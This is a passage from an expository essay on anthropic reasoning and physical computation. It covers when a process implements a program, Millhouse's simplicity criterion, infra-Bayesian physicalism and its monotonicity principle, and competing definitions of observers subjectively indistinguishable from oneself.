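Suppose that 1,000 of the 1,024 apparent candidates in World B are replays, machines that step through a stored copy of someone's brain states. If a trace of brain states is enough for experience, B has 1,024 candidates. Otherwise it has 24. Cai could test its two hypotheses because they predicted different colours. But a replay and its original have the same record, and will continue to if the stored copy is long enough. Someone who holds either view therefore can't expect a future observation to settle the question.

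The causal conditions for implementing an algorithm exclude rocks and walls in any world like ours, but they don't settle disagreements about replays or about how similar the causal structure has to be. Some participants in the online discussions conclude that no fact settles whether a physical process implements an algorithm, which goes further than the arguments require. In infra-Bayesian physicalism, each hypothesis includes which computations a world runs, and in some decision problems an agent's choice to press a button depends on this.

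### Judging a process by its outputs

On a more pragmatic proposal, a physical process implements a program to the extent that its results correlate with the program's output, regardless of what happens inside the process. The advantage is that we can measure correlations. By this standard, a rock does not play chess, because its behaviour does not vary with the positions on a chessboard.

This test misses differences in how processes produce their outputs, as two ways of sorting a list show. Insertion sort takes the items one at a time and puts each in its place among those already in order. Merge sort splits the list in half, sorts each half in the same way, and then merges the results. Both return the same output for every list of numbers, but for a list of 1,000 items, insertion sort can need 499,500 comparisons, while merge sort never needs more than 9,000. If experience depends on the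 steps of a computation, two processes with perfectly correlated outputs could have quite different experiences.

The machine that tests for primes and always outputs 0 is an extreme case of the same problem, because its output matches that of a machine that does nothing with its input. Putnam thought that the computational theory of mind reduces to a theory about behaviour in this way. Anyone who uses the output test accepts that result.

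Correlation also comes in degrees, and no single number describes how two variables depend on each other. Requiring a perfect match would exclude a process that is identical to you except for one misprinted digit. A looser standard would include a printer that prints whatever you type, even though it does none of your thinking.

Despite the sorting example, matching outputs may be all you need to work out what your choice will affect or which other choices will agree with it. But what you could be depends on what your record contains. A reasoner that remembers only the list it received and the list it returned cannot tell whether it ran merge sort or insertion sort, so on its evidence it could be either. If it also remembers the intermediate comparisons, it can rule one out, even though the output test would still treat the two processes as equivalent.

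### Charging for the length of the bridge

Putnam's definition of A and B is a list of what the rock did in each minute. The list is short for seven minutes, but a million steps need a million entries. Millhouse (2019), in *A Simplicity Criterion for Physical Computation*, proposes comparing interpretations by this kind of complexity. An interpretation consists of two maps, one from physical states to the states of an abstract machine and one from the machine's inputs to interventions in the physical system. It must get the counterfactuals right. The criterion favours whichever rival interpretation a shorter program can compute.

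There is sometimes a shorter way to cheat than using a list. A bridge could use the rock as a clock, run a chess program for as many steps as the clock has ticked, and attribute the result to the rock. This bridge is hardly longer than the chess program, and its length does not depend on how long the game lasts.

Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, discusses cases where the mapping from a physical process to a computation performs the computation itself. To play chess with a waterfall, you would have to encode the board position in the water's initial state and read a good move from its final state. Aaronson conjectures that any program that does this could be replaced by an equally good one that needs similar time and memory but no waterfall. The same difficulty comes up when computer scientists try to define the hardest problems that can be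 solved in polynomial time, which roughly means reasonably quickly. If the translation from one problem to another may itself use polynomial time, every such problem counts as one of the hardest, because the translation can solve the original problem and ignore the other one. Computer scientists therefore limit the translation to a very small memory. Aaronson concludes that two computations are equivalent in an interesting sense only if the translation between them is too weak to perform either.

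This is a limit on power, which differs from a limit on length because a short program can do a great deal of computation. *Virtual Machines and Real Implementations* (2018), also by Millhouse, explains that the simplicity criterion measures a bridge's length relative to the complexity of the machine it attributes to the physical system. A bridge that contains the entire chess program is not simple by this standard, even if the program is short.

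Hutter's estimate gives a rough idea of how much a length penalty achieves. A bridge to your brain needs a program that reads nerves. To produce your whole record, a bridge to a rock also needs a source for what you saw and heard, and the shortest source is probably a simulation of the physics that produced it. By Hutter's low estimate, that adds 16,000 bits, which divides the bridge's weight by 2^16,000. Specifying one cubic metre of the region he considered takes about 269 bits, so the region contains about 2^269 of them. Even if each held a rock, together they would have a negligible share of the weight.

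This argument requires the bridge to read only the rock. Otherwise, the bridge could read your brain and label the result as the rock's, which would add little more than the length of the rock's address to the description. The argument also requires a long record, as Hutter's own comparison does.

Ordinary computers test whether the penalty excludes too much. A computer with virtual memory moves its data, so one variable may occupy many places in a single run. Chalmers worried that his demand for separate regions would wrongly exclude such machines, and other critics said the same of any rule that favours simple maps. Millhouse argues that they overstate the complexity, because the machine keeps a record of where it put everything and a short program can read that record.

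Encryption is a harder case. Some methods let a computer process encrypted data without holding the key. Suppose a computer runs a detailed brain simulation this way, and someone destroys the only copy of the 256-bit key. A bridge that includes the key is 256 bits longer than one for an unencrypted simulation. A much shorter bridge could try every possible key until the decrypted data made sense, which would take up to 2^256 attempts. The simulation therefore still counts as a mind at almost full weight if only the bridge's length matters, while a limit on the bridge's computing power would exclude it, and neither result is obviously right.

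Millhouse treats implementation as a matter of degree, and considers ways to add a threshold but endorses none. A threshold would give a definite list of candidates, but two almost identical machines could fall on opposite sides of it. Degrees avoid this problem but still depend on the choice of universal machine. That choice hardly matters for the rock, whose bridge is thousands of bits too long, but it could reverse the order of two bridges to a damaged brain or to a partial simulation of one.

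## Asking which computations the world runs

A bridge starts with physical states and translates them into an observation record. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2021), the AI researchers Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel start instead with a reasoner that knows its own program. The program takes a history of observations and actions as input and returns an action. The reasoner asks whether each possible world runs this program, and on which inputs. Because the inputs include observations, the answer also determines what the reasoner should expect to see in that world.

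### The case against bridges

Hutter estimates that one person's address takes 111 bits, which makes a separate location program seem like a small addition. But Kosoy and Appel think a complete bridge is probably longer than the laws of physics. An ideal Solomonoff reasoner would still learn it after a limited number of mistakes, but a practical learner could need far more time. For example, an agent that is rewarded only for entering the right password needs on the order of 2^n attempts to find one that is only n bits long.

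They also object that bridges give the observer a special place in physics. Suppose someone throws a towel over an AI system's camera and every pixel turns black. The system might consider the hypothesis that normal physics holds until all its pixels are black, and that a constant of nature then changes. In terms of the system's observations, "all pixels are black" is a short condition. It might add 20 bits, which leaves the hypothesis with about a millionth of the weight of normal physics. Stating the same condition in terms of particles would require a description of the camera, which could take many thousands of bits. Odds of a million to one are less safe than they may sound, because the system has a similar doubt about every event that is simple to describe in terms of its observations.

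Such a system also cannot favour the theory of evolution for explaining why the system exists, because all its hypotheses already assume that it does. Kosoy and Appel also want to weaken the malign-prior argument, in which agents elsewhere exploit a reasoner's preference for short bridges.

### Belief as a set of probability distributions

Their alternative depends on a different way of representing uncertainty. Suppose you know only that a coin lands heads with a probability between 0.3 and 0.6. One ticket pays 10 if the coin lands heads, and another pays 4 either way. If you settle on the middle of the range, 0.45, you expect 4.5 from the first ticket and take it. If you keep the whole range and judge each ticket by its worst case, the first is worth 3, so you take the second. Economists call uncertainty without a definite probability Knightian. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning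 and decision in which a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and the agent picks the policy with the smallest worst-case expected loss over the set.

In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy explained the motivation to Filan using a sequence of bits whose even positions follow a simple rule. Suppose a Bayesian treats the odd bits as fair coin flips, but only a third of them are ones. No hypothesis in the prior fits the whole sequence, so the Bayesian may fail to learn the rule. A hypothesis that states the rule and allows every distribution over the odd bits avoids this problem. A reasoner inside a world is always in a similar position, because it is smaller than the world and can't hold a complete model of it.

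### One program and one lamp

A hypothesis in infra-Bayesian physicalism covers both mathematics and physics. The mathematical part is a table that lists an output for every program. Only one table is correct, but the reasoner can't run every program and so doesn't know which. The tables also list outputs for programs that never halt, which causes no problems because no observation could contradict those outputs. The physical part is a set of states that the world could be in. One hypothesis may describe these states in terms of atoms and another in terms of tennis balls. The whole hypothesis is a set of probability distributions over pairs of a table and a physical state.

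The smallest interesting case has one program, which outputs 0 or 1, and a world that consists of a lamp. The reasoner has no idea what the program outputs, so it allows every probability for that, but it knows how the lamp depends on the output. Here are three such worlds, with illustrative numbers:

| World | Chance the lamp is on if the output is 0 | Chance the lamp is on if the output is 1 | Greatest chance that the program is not running |
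|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp copies the output | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Lamp partly depends on it | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Lamp ignores it | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The last column is based on the idea that a world runs a program if the world would look different had the program returned something else. The program is certainly running if the lamp copies its output, but there is no evidence that it is running if the lamp ignores the output.

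In the middle world, we can split the lamp's behaviour into two parts. With probability 0.4, the lamp does not depend on the program and is on with probability 0.75. With probability 0.6, it matches the program's output. The lamp is therefore on with probability 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3 when the output is 0, and 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9 when the output is 1, as required. Kosoy and Appel prove the general rule for one program with one output bit. The chance that the program is not running is at most 1 − d, where d is the total variation distance between the distributions for output 0 and output 1, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event.

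The bridge transform extends this test to any number of programs. It takes the joint belief Θ about tables and physical states, and adds a third item, α, which is the set of tables that the physical facts leave open. With one program, α = {1} means that the program runs and returns 1, while α = {0, 1} means that the world leaves its output open, so it does not run. A distribution over triples (y, α, x), where y is the true table and x the physical state, belongs to the transformed belief if it meets two conditions:

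1. The true table y is always in α.
2. Take any function s from tables to tables, replace y with s(y) everywhere, delete the cases where s(y) is not in α, and then ignore α. The result must belong to Θ.

The second condition lets us change the mathematics freely as long as we respect what the physical facts have settled. For the lamp that copies the output, consider the triple (1, {0, 1}, on), in which the program is not running. Changing the output to 0 gives a lamp that is on when the output is 0, which Θ rules out, so the triple fails. The triple (1, {1}, on) passes because 0 is outside α, so the case where the output changes to 0 is deleted. For the lamp that ignores the program, we can change the output without changing the lamp's behaviour, so α = {0, 1} passes.

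### Why a single distribution is not enough

The transform is useless with ordinary probability because, as Kosoy says, on Bayesian hypotheses "more or less, all programs are always running". The example of the lamp that doesn't depend on the program shows why. Suppose the reasoner's only distribution gives each output a probability of 1/2, independently of the lamp. If the program were not running, we could change its output to 1 in every case and still have an acceptable distribution. But this change raises the probability of output 1 to 1, and the reasoner accepts only 1/2. The program therefore counts as running, even though it has no effect on the lamp. The result is only approximate because the theory also admits partial distributions, whose probabilities sum to less than one, and some of these pass the test.

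Mathematical knowledge has a similar effect even when beliefs are sets. If a hypothesis includes the fact that 2 + 2 = 4, it allows no other output, so 2 + 2 counts as running in every world the hypothesis describes. Which programs run then seems to depend on what the reasoner knows. Kosoy and Appel answer that the reasoner is part of the world, so once it has learned a fact, the world contains a trace of that fact, and another reasoner could agree that the trace is there. They leave open whether this makes the matter fully objective. Their answer doesn't help with lifeless worlds, where 2 + 2 still counts as running even though nobody has learned the sum.

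The order of the steps also matters, so Kosoy and Appel apply the transform to each hypothesis separately before combining the results. Suppose one hypothesis has the lamp on exactly when the output is 1, and another has it on exactly when the output is 0. The program runs under both. But if the reasoner first blends them half and half, the lamp is on half the time whatever the output, and the program may not be running. Applying the transform first means that a reasoner who doesn't know which voltage in a circuit stands for 1 can still conclude that the circuit computes.

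### Finding yourself by your own program

Kosoy described to Filan a procedure for checking whether a hypothesis predicts that you will see a red room. You take your own program with the red room as its input, and suppose first that it outputs "raise the left hand", then that it outputs "raise the right hand". If the world would look different in the two cases under the hypothesis, then the hypothesis predicts that you will see a red room. Kosoy and Appel prove that this procedure finds exactly the histories that occur when the world consists of an agent and a separate environment, and nothing else in the world simulates the agent.

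On any ordinary theory of rocks and walls, they don't count as running a chess program under this test. We can relabel a rock's states to match a run of the program, but the rock would have gone through the same states if the program had chosen another move. The test is otherwise very liberal. According to *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025), arranging 63 objects in a 7 by 9 grid is enough to run the computation 7 × 9. By that standard, a replay of your recorded brain states would also count as running your program, since the recording would be different if your program had responded differently. The test also can't distinguish merge sort from insertion sort, because anyone who knows that they return the same lists can't suppose that one output changes without the other.

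Kosoy and Appel say that their hypotheses need no bridge, so a bridge adds nothing to their length. One advantage is that a reasoner that looks for its own program can ignore clumps of dust, whereas a reasoner with a bridge starts out treating it as almost as likely that it is a clump of dust as that it is a robot. But a hypothesis still has to specify how physical states depend on the outputs of programs. Equations for electrons don't include the reasoner's program, so either the hypothesis adds that a certain chip computes it, which takes bits, or the reasoner has to work that out from the equations, which takes computation. Kosoy told Filan that the prior starts with no preference for particular links of this kind and that the agent learns them from evidence. She and Appel left the definition of a simplicity prior over their hypotheses to future work, so we can't yet say how much shorter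 the hypotheses are without a bridge.

The reasoner must also know its own program. A computer program can obtain its own source code by a standard construction, but no person knows theirs. A machine that differs from you in even one output runs a different program, however similar its experience may be to yours.

### Copies and empty worlds

The number of copies makes no difference in this theory. Kosoy defended this to Filan by imagining the same AI program running on two servers in different rooms, which we might call two copies. We could then put the servers side by side, or replace them with one machine that computes every byte twice to catch errors, or one that has thicker wires. There is no clear point at which two copies become one, so Kosoy concludes that a world either runs a program on a given input or does not. The 1,024 candidates in World B share one record, so if they all run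 the reasoner's program, they count once. World A keeps the eightfold advantage from its shorter program.

When copies have different histories, however, the theory treats the running of each one as a separate fact. For example, a world can run your program both on a red room and on a green one.

Like an updateless reasoner, the agent chooses a complete policy in advance instead of deleting worlds as evidence arrives. A world influences that choice only if the agent's loss there depends on the policy. In a world that never runs the agent's program, the loss is the same under every policy. Worlds 1 and 2 in the five-worlds example would lose their influence for this reason. A world that runs the agent's program on every possible input also has little influence, because everything happens there whatever the agent does. Kosoy and Appel note that one can construct exceptions, such as an agent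 that cares only about its actions and not about what it observes. Still, this gives a reason to neglect the program that runs every program, which Hutter's rule penalised only by a constant.

A world might also run the agent's program on a false history, for example in a simulation that begins with memories of events that never happened. If the agent had to choose for these copies too, it could never trust its memory enough to learn. Kosoy and Appel therefore let a policy determine the agent's action on a history only when the world has also run the program on every earlier part of that history. They call this definition tentative.

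### More computation can never be worse

An agent of this kind cares about which programs run and what they output. A selfish agent cares about the inputs on which the world runs the agent's program. An agent that wants diamonds needs a model of physics that defines what a diamond is. It wants the world to run the parts of that model that contain many diamonds, and it values a perfect simulation of a diamond as much as a real one.

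Kosoy and Appel found that this framework restricts what an agent can care about. Under their monotonicity principle, running an additional program can never increase the loss. Suppose the only possible experiences are a painful red room and a pleasant green one. If an agent assigns a loss of 8 to a world with only the red room and 2 to a world with only the green one, it must assign at most 2 to a world with both. It must also assign at least 8 to a world where it doesn't exist, so it can't prefer non-existence to the red room.

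The principle follows because the bridge transform can establish that a program runs but never that it doesn't. A lamp's behavior may not depend on a program even though its atoms, or something smaller still, do. Kosoy and Appel want a more detailed description to narrow the reasoner's uncertainty, so the coarser description has to leave this possibility open. Now suppose an agent assigns a loss of 10 to a world that runs a program in which someone suffers, and 0 to a world that doesn't. In the worst case the program is already running somewhere, so the expected loss is 10 whatever the agent does, and the agent has no reason to give up anything to prevent the suffering. For a selfish agent, death becomes the worst outcome and extra copies of itself are never harmful, while for other agents the worst outcome is the destruction of everything they care about.

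*Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* derives much the same result without the bridge transform. It assumes that the harm of torturing perfect copies of a person grows less than proportionally with the number of copies. Someone then offers an infra-Bayesian agent a deal in which it creates a person and tortures them for a hundred years, and a child gets an ice cream. In the worst case, the unobserved parts of the universe already contain vast numbers of copies of that torture and none of that ice cream. One more victim then adds almost nothing to the loss, so the agent accepts. An ordinary Bayesian might also suspect that a large universe contains copies of both events, but would have no reason to expect more copies of the torture, and would refuse. Kosoy replied that the argument works only if the agent can never rule out that any given thing is being simulated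 somewhere. Infra-Bayesian physicalism does assume this, to get mathematical properties that she thinks matter for learning, though she accepts that they may be unnecessary.

Kosoy and Appel offered four responses of their own, roughly from most to least plausible:

- Humans may not be perfect physicalists, so the principle need not describe them.
- The formalism may simply be wrong.
- No agent can be certain that death is the end, so a person who prefers death to suffering may be giving some probability to an afterlife.
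- We may have to accept the principle, strange as it is.

The third response seems strained, because many people who hold this preference say they expect nothing after death. The first concedes that the theory doesn't describe reasoners like us. Kosoy and Appel also argued that an AI system that followed a monotonic version of a person's values would usually do nearly as well as that person could wish. They named an exception, where the choice is between destroying everything and an even worse future. This case worries critics most.

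### Letting programs not run

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* removes the principle by changing the transform. Its "conservative" version starts from the cases in which the physical facts determine as few mathematical facts as the belief allows. A program then counts as running only if the belief gives a reason why it must be. When the lamp ignores the program, the program is not running under the conservative transform, and an agent can now prefer that it not run. The change also lets an agent care about several copies of itself in more ways. In the original version, a selfish agent's loss depended only on its best-off copy.

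The conservative transform loses consistency between broader and narrower beliefs. Suppose a world has only one physical state, and a program outputs 1 or 2. If you know nothing about the output, the conservative transform implies that the program is not running. If you then learn that the output is 1, it implies that the program is running. Learning a fact should only rule possibilities out, but here it adds one that the earlier belief had excluded. The original transform avoids this because it leaves both possibilities open before you learn the output. Kosoy and Appel considered a similar repair in 2021 and expected it to interfere with learning. The 2025 paper identifies the lack of a learning theory as the largest remaining gap, so nobody knows yet how serious the interference is.

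### Agents that predict their own actions

Meulemans and colleagues describe embedded agents whose hypotheses are universes that include the agent. These agents use ordinary probabilities and don't need to know their own program. They update on their actions as well as their observations, so their choices become evidence about the rest of the world.

Suppose an agent considers two universes equally likely. In the first, it and another agent each cooperate with probability 0.9, and in the second, each cooperates with probability 0.1. Before acting, it gives the other agent a 0.5 chance of cooperating. If it then cooperates and updates on its own action, the first universe becomes nine times as likely as the second, and the other agent's chance of cooperating rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. An agent that updates only on its observations would stay at 0.5 until it saw what the other agent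 did. Self-AIXI, an earlier self-predicting version of AIXI, would also stay at 0.5, because it keeps its beliefs about its policy separate from its beliefs about the environment.

Meulemans and colleagues prove that a Solomonoff prior always links the two kinds of belief to some extent, since a program that reuses one routine for two agents is shorter than one that describes each from scratch. They also construct a predictor whose hypotheses include programs that query the predictor itself, which lets agents predict one another without an endless regress. A drawback of the linked beliefs is that an agent may believe any departure from its usual policy would be evidence that it lives in a terrible universe, in which case it will never depart from the policy and find out otherwise.

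This explains how an agent can learn about itself, but it doesn't locate the agent in a physical world. A program that generates the agent's history by simulating a whole planet still has to select one inhabitant's actions and observations, and the code for that makes the program longer, as Hutter's location program does. Meulemans and colleagues also exclude cases in which the agent or its environment modifies the agent's policy, so their theory doesn't cover the hardware changes that revisable bridges were meant to handle.

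Infra-Bayesian physicalism comes closer, because its hypotheses describe a world from no one's point of view and the bridge transform finds the agent's program in it. But the result is a list of inputs on which the program runs, which doesn't give the agent a location. If two rooms contain the same program with the same history, the theory doesn't single out either room as yours. If one copy then sees red and the other sees green, the theory includes both outcomes and assigns a loss to the pair, but it gives no probability that you will see red. Kosoy and Appel suggest that agents like us might need to add a "theory of epiphenomena" that predicts which of several copies "I" will experience.

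## Deciding which observers count as indistinguishable from you

The example of World B assumed that 1,024 of its inhabitants fit the reasoner's evidence. To check that number, you would ask of each inhabitant whether your evidence rules out that you are them. Those who remain are subjectively indistinguishable from you. Nick Bostrom, in the chapter *Observation Selection Theory*, says that two observer-moments stand in this relation if they cannot tell which of them they are. Thinking "I am this one, not that one" does not tell them apart, because both can think it. But someone with a pain in the toe can tell that they are not the person with a pain in the finger.

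In *Anthropics without Reference Classes*, Tomasik imagines a simple agent called George who has observed only that the sky is blue and the grass is green. Other agents with the same observations may live on other planets, under different laws of physics, or a billion years later. Their beards may be black or white, but George can't see his own beard, so he could be any of them. If 1,024 agents match him and 400 of them have black beards, seeing a black beard in a mirror would cut the candidates to 400. Until he looks, beard color makes no difference because it is not part of his evidence. It is much harder to say what a person's evidence includes.

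### Your history and your memory

One rule is that a candidate must have received the same data as you over a whole lifetime. This works for computer programs that save every observation as a number, because we can compare their lists directly, after converting them to the same format if necessary. Hutter's method also uses this rule, since his location program has to output the entire observation record.

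The rule fails for people because they forget. Suppose two lives match exactly, except that one morning thirty years ago one person ate toast and the other ate porridge, and neither remembers it. Their lifetime data differ, so under the rule neither could be the other, yet neither can tell which one they are. If you have permanently lost 20 bits of your record, up to 2^20 (about a million) different records fit what you have left, but the rule includes only observers whose record matches your actual one.

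We could instead require that observers' present memories match. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, define an imaginary reasoner, Alice, by all her memories and biographical details, down to the name of her childhood pet. This deals with the forgotten breakfast. But as Tomasik points out, people cannot retrieve everything they retain, and some experiences survive only implicitly, in the connections between neurons. A woman may be able to ride a bicycle without remembering learning. If the changed connections count as memory, she differs from everyone who never learned, even when she has no idea whether she can ride. It seems better to treat the skill like George's beard, as a fact about her that she has not yet observed.

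Memories also don't include what an observer is experiencing now. Two people with the same memories may have just begun to feel pain in different places, and they can use that difference to tell themselves apart.

### Everything you are aware of at once

In *Consciousness and the Quantum* (2011), the physicist Don Page defines a conscious perception as everything that someone is consciously aware of at once, including both memories and sensations. If you remember breakfast while looking at a clock, the memory and the sight of the clock belong to one perception. *Typicality Derived* (2008) equates these perceptions with Bostrom's observer-moments and counts any two with different contents as different observations. On this definition, the observers you might be are those whose perceptions have exactly the same content as yours.

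The perceptions must be complete to prevent double counting. Page (2009), in *The Born Rule Dies*, illustrates this with a toy universe made of binary digits, in which observers see short strings. Suppose 0101 and 01010 both count as possible observations, and every observer sees 01010. Every observer then also sees 0101, so each observation has probability one and the probabilities sum to two. Using strings of one fixed length solves the problem, as does marking their ends, for example by requiring every observation to begin and end with 00 and have no other 00 in between. Double counting can also occur with groups of observers. Three people can supply three observations, or one observation that combines all their data, but not all seven possible combinations at once.

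This theory doesn't treat lasting persons as basic. According to *Probabilities Don't Matter*, nothing in the theory determines whether two perceptions belong to the same conscious being, and a perception need not have a precise place or time. If all 1,024 candidates in World B have the same perception, that perception is a single item in the theory, and the number of candidates can matter only by affecting its weight. Page doesn't say which physical states produce which perceptions, and he distrusts anyone who claims to know.

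Tomasik objects that the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued against the idea of a unified moment of experience with clear boundaries. Dennett and Kinsbourne maintain that there is no place in the brain where everything comes together for an inner observer. In an experiment they discuss, two spots of different colours flash one after the other, a short distance apart. People report a single spot that moves and abruptly changes colour halfway. The brain cannot have produced the change of colour before it identified the second spot, yet the change seems to happen before the moving spot reaches the second position. Dennett and Kinsbourne conclude that the brain holds several drafts of what is happening and keeps revising them. People give different accounts depending on when they are asked, and none of these is the true record of the experience.

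Tomasik's example is a small yellow duck at the edge of Bob's vision. Neurons in V1, the first area of the cortex to process vision, respond to the duck, but it doesn't register in Bob's higher thoughts. Joe's situation is the same except that there is no duck. Tomasik concludes that Bob and Joe are indistinguishable at that moment. Page could agree, since Bob isn't aware of the duck. The case is harder if Bob would mention something yellow when asked immediately, but not when asked a second later. If Dennett and Kinsbourne are right, there may be no fact about whether the duck was part of Bob's perception, and so no fact about whether Joe's perception was the same.

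The objection applies only to brief or marginal contents. Dennett and Kinsbourne say the timing is blurred by up to several hundred milliseconds, which gives no reason to doubt that someone who stares at a duck for a minute differs from someone who does not. But a definition that requires a complete match must determine whether each marginal content matches, and a person probably has many of them at any moment.

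### Matching brains and programs

Comparing physical states avoids the question of what a perception contains. Bostrom says that two observer-moments are indistinguishable if their brains are in exactly the same state, assuming that what people know depends only on their brain states. Some philosophers reject this assumption. They could say that when you see a tree, the tree itself is part of your evidence, which a brain in a vat with the same nerve signals would lack. Elga argues in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* that Dr Evil, who has a duplicate, should be as confident that he is the duplicate as that he is Dr Evil. Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, criticises both Elga's concept of evidence and his principle of indifference.

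Even if we grant the assumption, requiring an exact match is too strict, because it would separate Bob from Joe over a few neurons in V1. Tomasik also speculates that a brain with 10^16 atoms, instead of the usual 10^26 or so, might hold the observation you are making now, although it would have far less memory and reasoning ability. That brain could never be in the same state as yours, but it might still be one of your candidates.

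Matching programs instead of brains gives a similar result. Tomasik imagines 100 computers that run algorithm A and 2 that run algorithm B, where neither algorithm can tell which of the two it is. If only observers running the same program counted as indistinguishable, an instance of A would have to consider only the computers running A, even though it can't tell that it is running A. The probability that it is running A is 100/102, or about 98%, if it counts computers, and 1/2 if it counts algorithms. Tomasik does not decide between these answers. Infra-Bayesian physicalism avoids the problem by assuming that the reasoner knows its own program.

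### Asking whether you could be someone else

Tomasik suggests asking the observer. For example, someone describes to Susan an agent in another part of the multiverse and asks whether she is sure she is not that agent. She imagines the agent's situation and compares it with her own. If she can't rule the agent out, it is one of the observers she might be. Tomasik can rule out being the president of the United States, because the president has different looks and memories. A difference counts only if an observer can recognise it in a way that affects what the observer does next.

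This definition handles all the cases so far. Susan cannot use a forgotten breakfast, an untried skill or an unseen beard to rule anyone out, and Bob cannot use the duck. But Tomasik calls the definition crude, and it has several weaknesses. Asking the question can change the answer, since a description that mentions a duck may make Bob look for one. People can also be confidently wrong. A patient who believes he is Napoleon will say he is certainly not the patient in Room 12, even if he is. The relation may also hold in only one direction. If you can tell when you are awake but not when you are dreaming, you will leave the dreamer off your list while awake but include the waking person while dreaming.

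Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2026), in *Probabilistic inference in very large universes*, avoid relying on Susan's answer. They define an observer's subjective state as everything she believes, truly or falsely, about herself and her surroundings at one instant, including her memories and her view of her own thinking. Two observers match if they have the same subjective state, and an outsider with full access to both could check this. The patient who thinks he is Napoleon therefore matches anyone with exactly the same beliefs. However, this definition needs a complete list of beliefs, and people seem to believe many things they have never thought about, such as that they have never met anyone from Saturn.

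The two definitions give different answers when a person has the relevant data but not the time to use them. Suppose a notice says that the person in Room 1 sees a prime number on the wall and the person in Room 2 sees a number that is not prime. You see 3,599. If you tried dividing it by each prime, you would find on the seventeenth attempt that it is 59 × 61, so you are in Room 2. If you have only five seconds to answer, you may well be unable to rule out either room. Tomasik accepts that the two people could then count as indistinguishable. Under the definition that Azhar and colleagues use, they are distinguishable from the start because they believe they are looking at different numbers.

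The subjective state suits an ideal reasoner, such as one who uses Solomonoff induction and sees every consequence of the evidence immediately. The operational test is more realistic for Susan, who has to answer with the conclusions she has reached so far. Its drawback is that she can rule out candidates by thinking, without observing anything new, and the ordinary rules for updating probabilities do not cover this. By the time she finishes the division, she is also at a later observer-moment and remembers doing the calculation.

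### Chains of small differences

A further problem with any definition that ignores unnoticeable differences is that two observers can each be indistinguishable from a third but not from each other. Suppose the 1,024 candidates in World B each look at a red wall, each wall is very slightly darker than the one before, and people can tell two shades apart only if they are more than 10 steps apart. Candidate 500 can't rule out being candidate 510, and candidate 510 can't rule out being candidate 520, but candidate 500 can rule out being candidate 520. A chain of 103 indistinguishable pairs connects candidate 1, who sees pink, to candidate 1,024, who sees dark red.

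A relation is transitive if, whenever it holds between all neighbours in such a chain, it also holds between the first and last members. Indistinguishability is not transitive here, so it can't divide the candidates into separate groups. Bostrom needs such a division because his definition of reference classes puts every observer-moment into exactly one class. He counts two observer-moments as indistinguishable if their brains differ only imperceptibly, and later in the chapter he takes indistinguishable observer-moments to have the same total evidence. If all neighbours in the series of walls had the same total evidence, so would candidates 1 and 1,024.

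Philosophers have long discussed a similar series of colour patches, in which no two neighbours look different but the patches at the ends do. Deutsch argues in *Intentionalism and intransitivity* (2005) that the series shows that feeling the same is not transitive between experiences. According to *The phenomenal sorites and response dependence*, most philosophers since Nelson Goodman's work in 1951 had assumed that differences too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one, until Delia Graff Fara challenged this. In *Phenomenal continua and the sorites* (2001), Fara argues that looking the same must be transitive, because otherwise we would have to give up the truism that if two things look the same and one looks red, the other does too.

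If Fara is right, Page's perceptions may fall into distinct classes, but that doesn't settle which observers you could be. Farkas distinguishes experiences that share a phenomenal property, meaning a way they feel, from experiences that someone cannot know to be different. Your list of candidates depends on what you can know, and you may be unable to detect a small difference in how two walls look.

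We could repair the relation in several ways, but each has a drawback. We could put everyone connected by a chain of indistinguishable pairs into one class, but then the person who sees dark red would have to count the person who sees pink as someone she might be. We could instead say that two people match only if exactly the same people are indistinguishable from each of them. Candidate 500 would then differ from candidate 501, because only candidate 501 is indistinguishable from candidate 511, and every candidate would be in a class by herself. Or we could give up on classes and give each observer a separate list of the people indistinguishable from her. Candidate 500 would have 21 people on her list and candidate 1 would have only 11. But candidate 500 does not know that she is candidate 500, so she cannot work out exactly where her list ends.

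### Matches that come in degrees

Tomasik also describes a version in which matching is a matter of degree. Suppose universes of type X contain 10 observers who match you with certainty, and universes of type Y contain 100 observers who each have a 50% chance of having your observations, because their observations are noisy. The total weight is 10 × 1 = 10 for X and 100 × 0.5 = 50 for Y. If both types are equally common, you are five times as likely to be in a universe of type Y as in one of type X.

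In this example the grade is the chance that noise would give an observer exactly your observations. About 50 of the 100 observers in a universe of type Y will have those observations. The other 50 won't, so none of them is you. You can therefore use the grades to estimate the number of exact matches when you know the world only statistically. Tomasik accepts that a sufficiently detailed description of the observations would always turn the grades into a yes or no.

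This reading also helps with the red walls. Suppose a wall always gives people the impression "medium red" if its shade is between 495 and 505, half the time if it is up to 10 steps outside that range, and never otherwise. The 11 central candidates then have a total weight of 11 and the 20 outer ones a total weight of 10, so if you have this impression, you are in the central group with probability 11/21, or about 52%. No chain can form, because we compare each candidate with your impression and not with the next candidate. However, this requires you to have a definite impression, and Dennett and Kinsbourne would not always grant that you do.

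Tomasik also uses grades for doubts about your own observations and reasoning, but multiplying them by large populations can mislead. If a universe of type Y contains a million people who saw something different from you, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of misreading it as what you saw, about 1,000 of them will share your evidence. They rightly outweigh the 10 exact matches in X by 100 to 1. The same calculation would be meaningless if the one in a thousand measured resemblance. Someone who has 99.9% of your memories is not 99.9% likely to be you, because a single clear memory that they lack is enough to rule them out. Tomasik's grades also differ from Millhouse's degrees of implementation, which concern whether a physical process carries a record at all.

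### From a list of candidates to a reference class

Your reference class is the set of observers from which you reason as if you had been drawn at random. It could be just the set of your candidates, which Bostrom calls the minimal reference class. He finds this neat and free of arbitrary choices but rejects it, partly because of the following example. Two theories are equally probable at first, and under both there are three rooms with one observer in each. Two of the observers have black beards under the first theory and only one does under the second, and the rest have white beards. Everyone knows the colour of their own beard, and yours is black.

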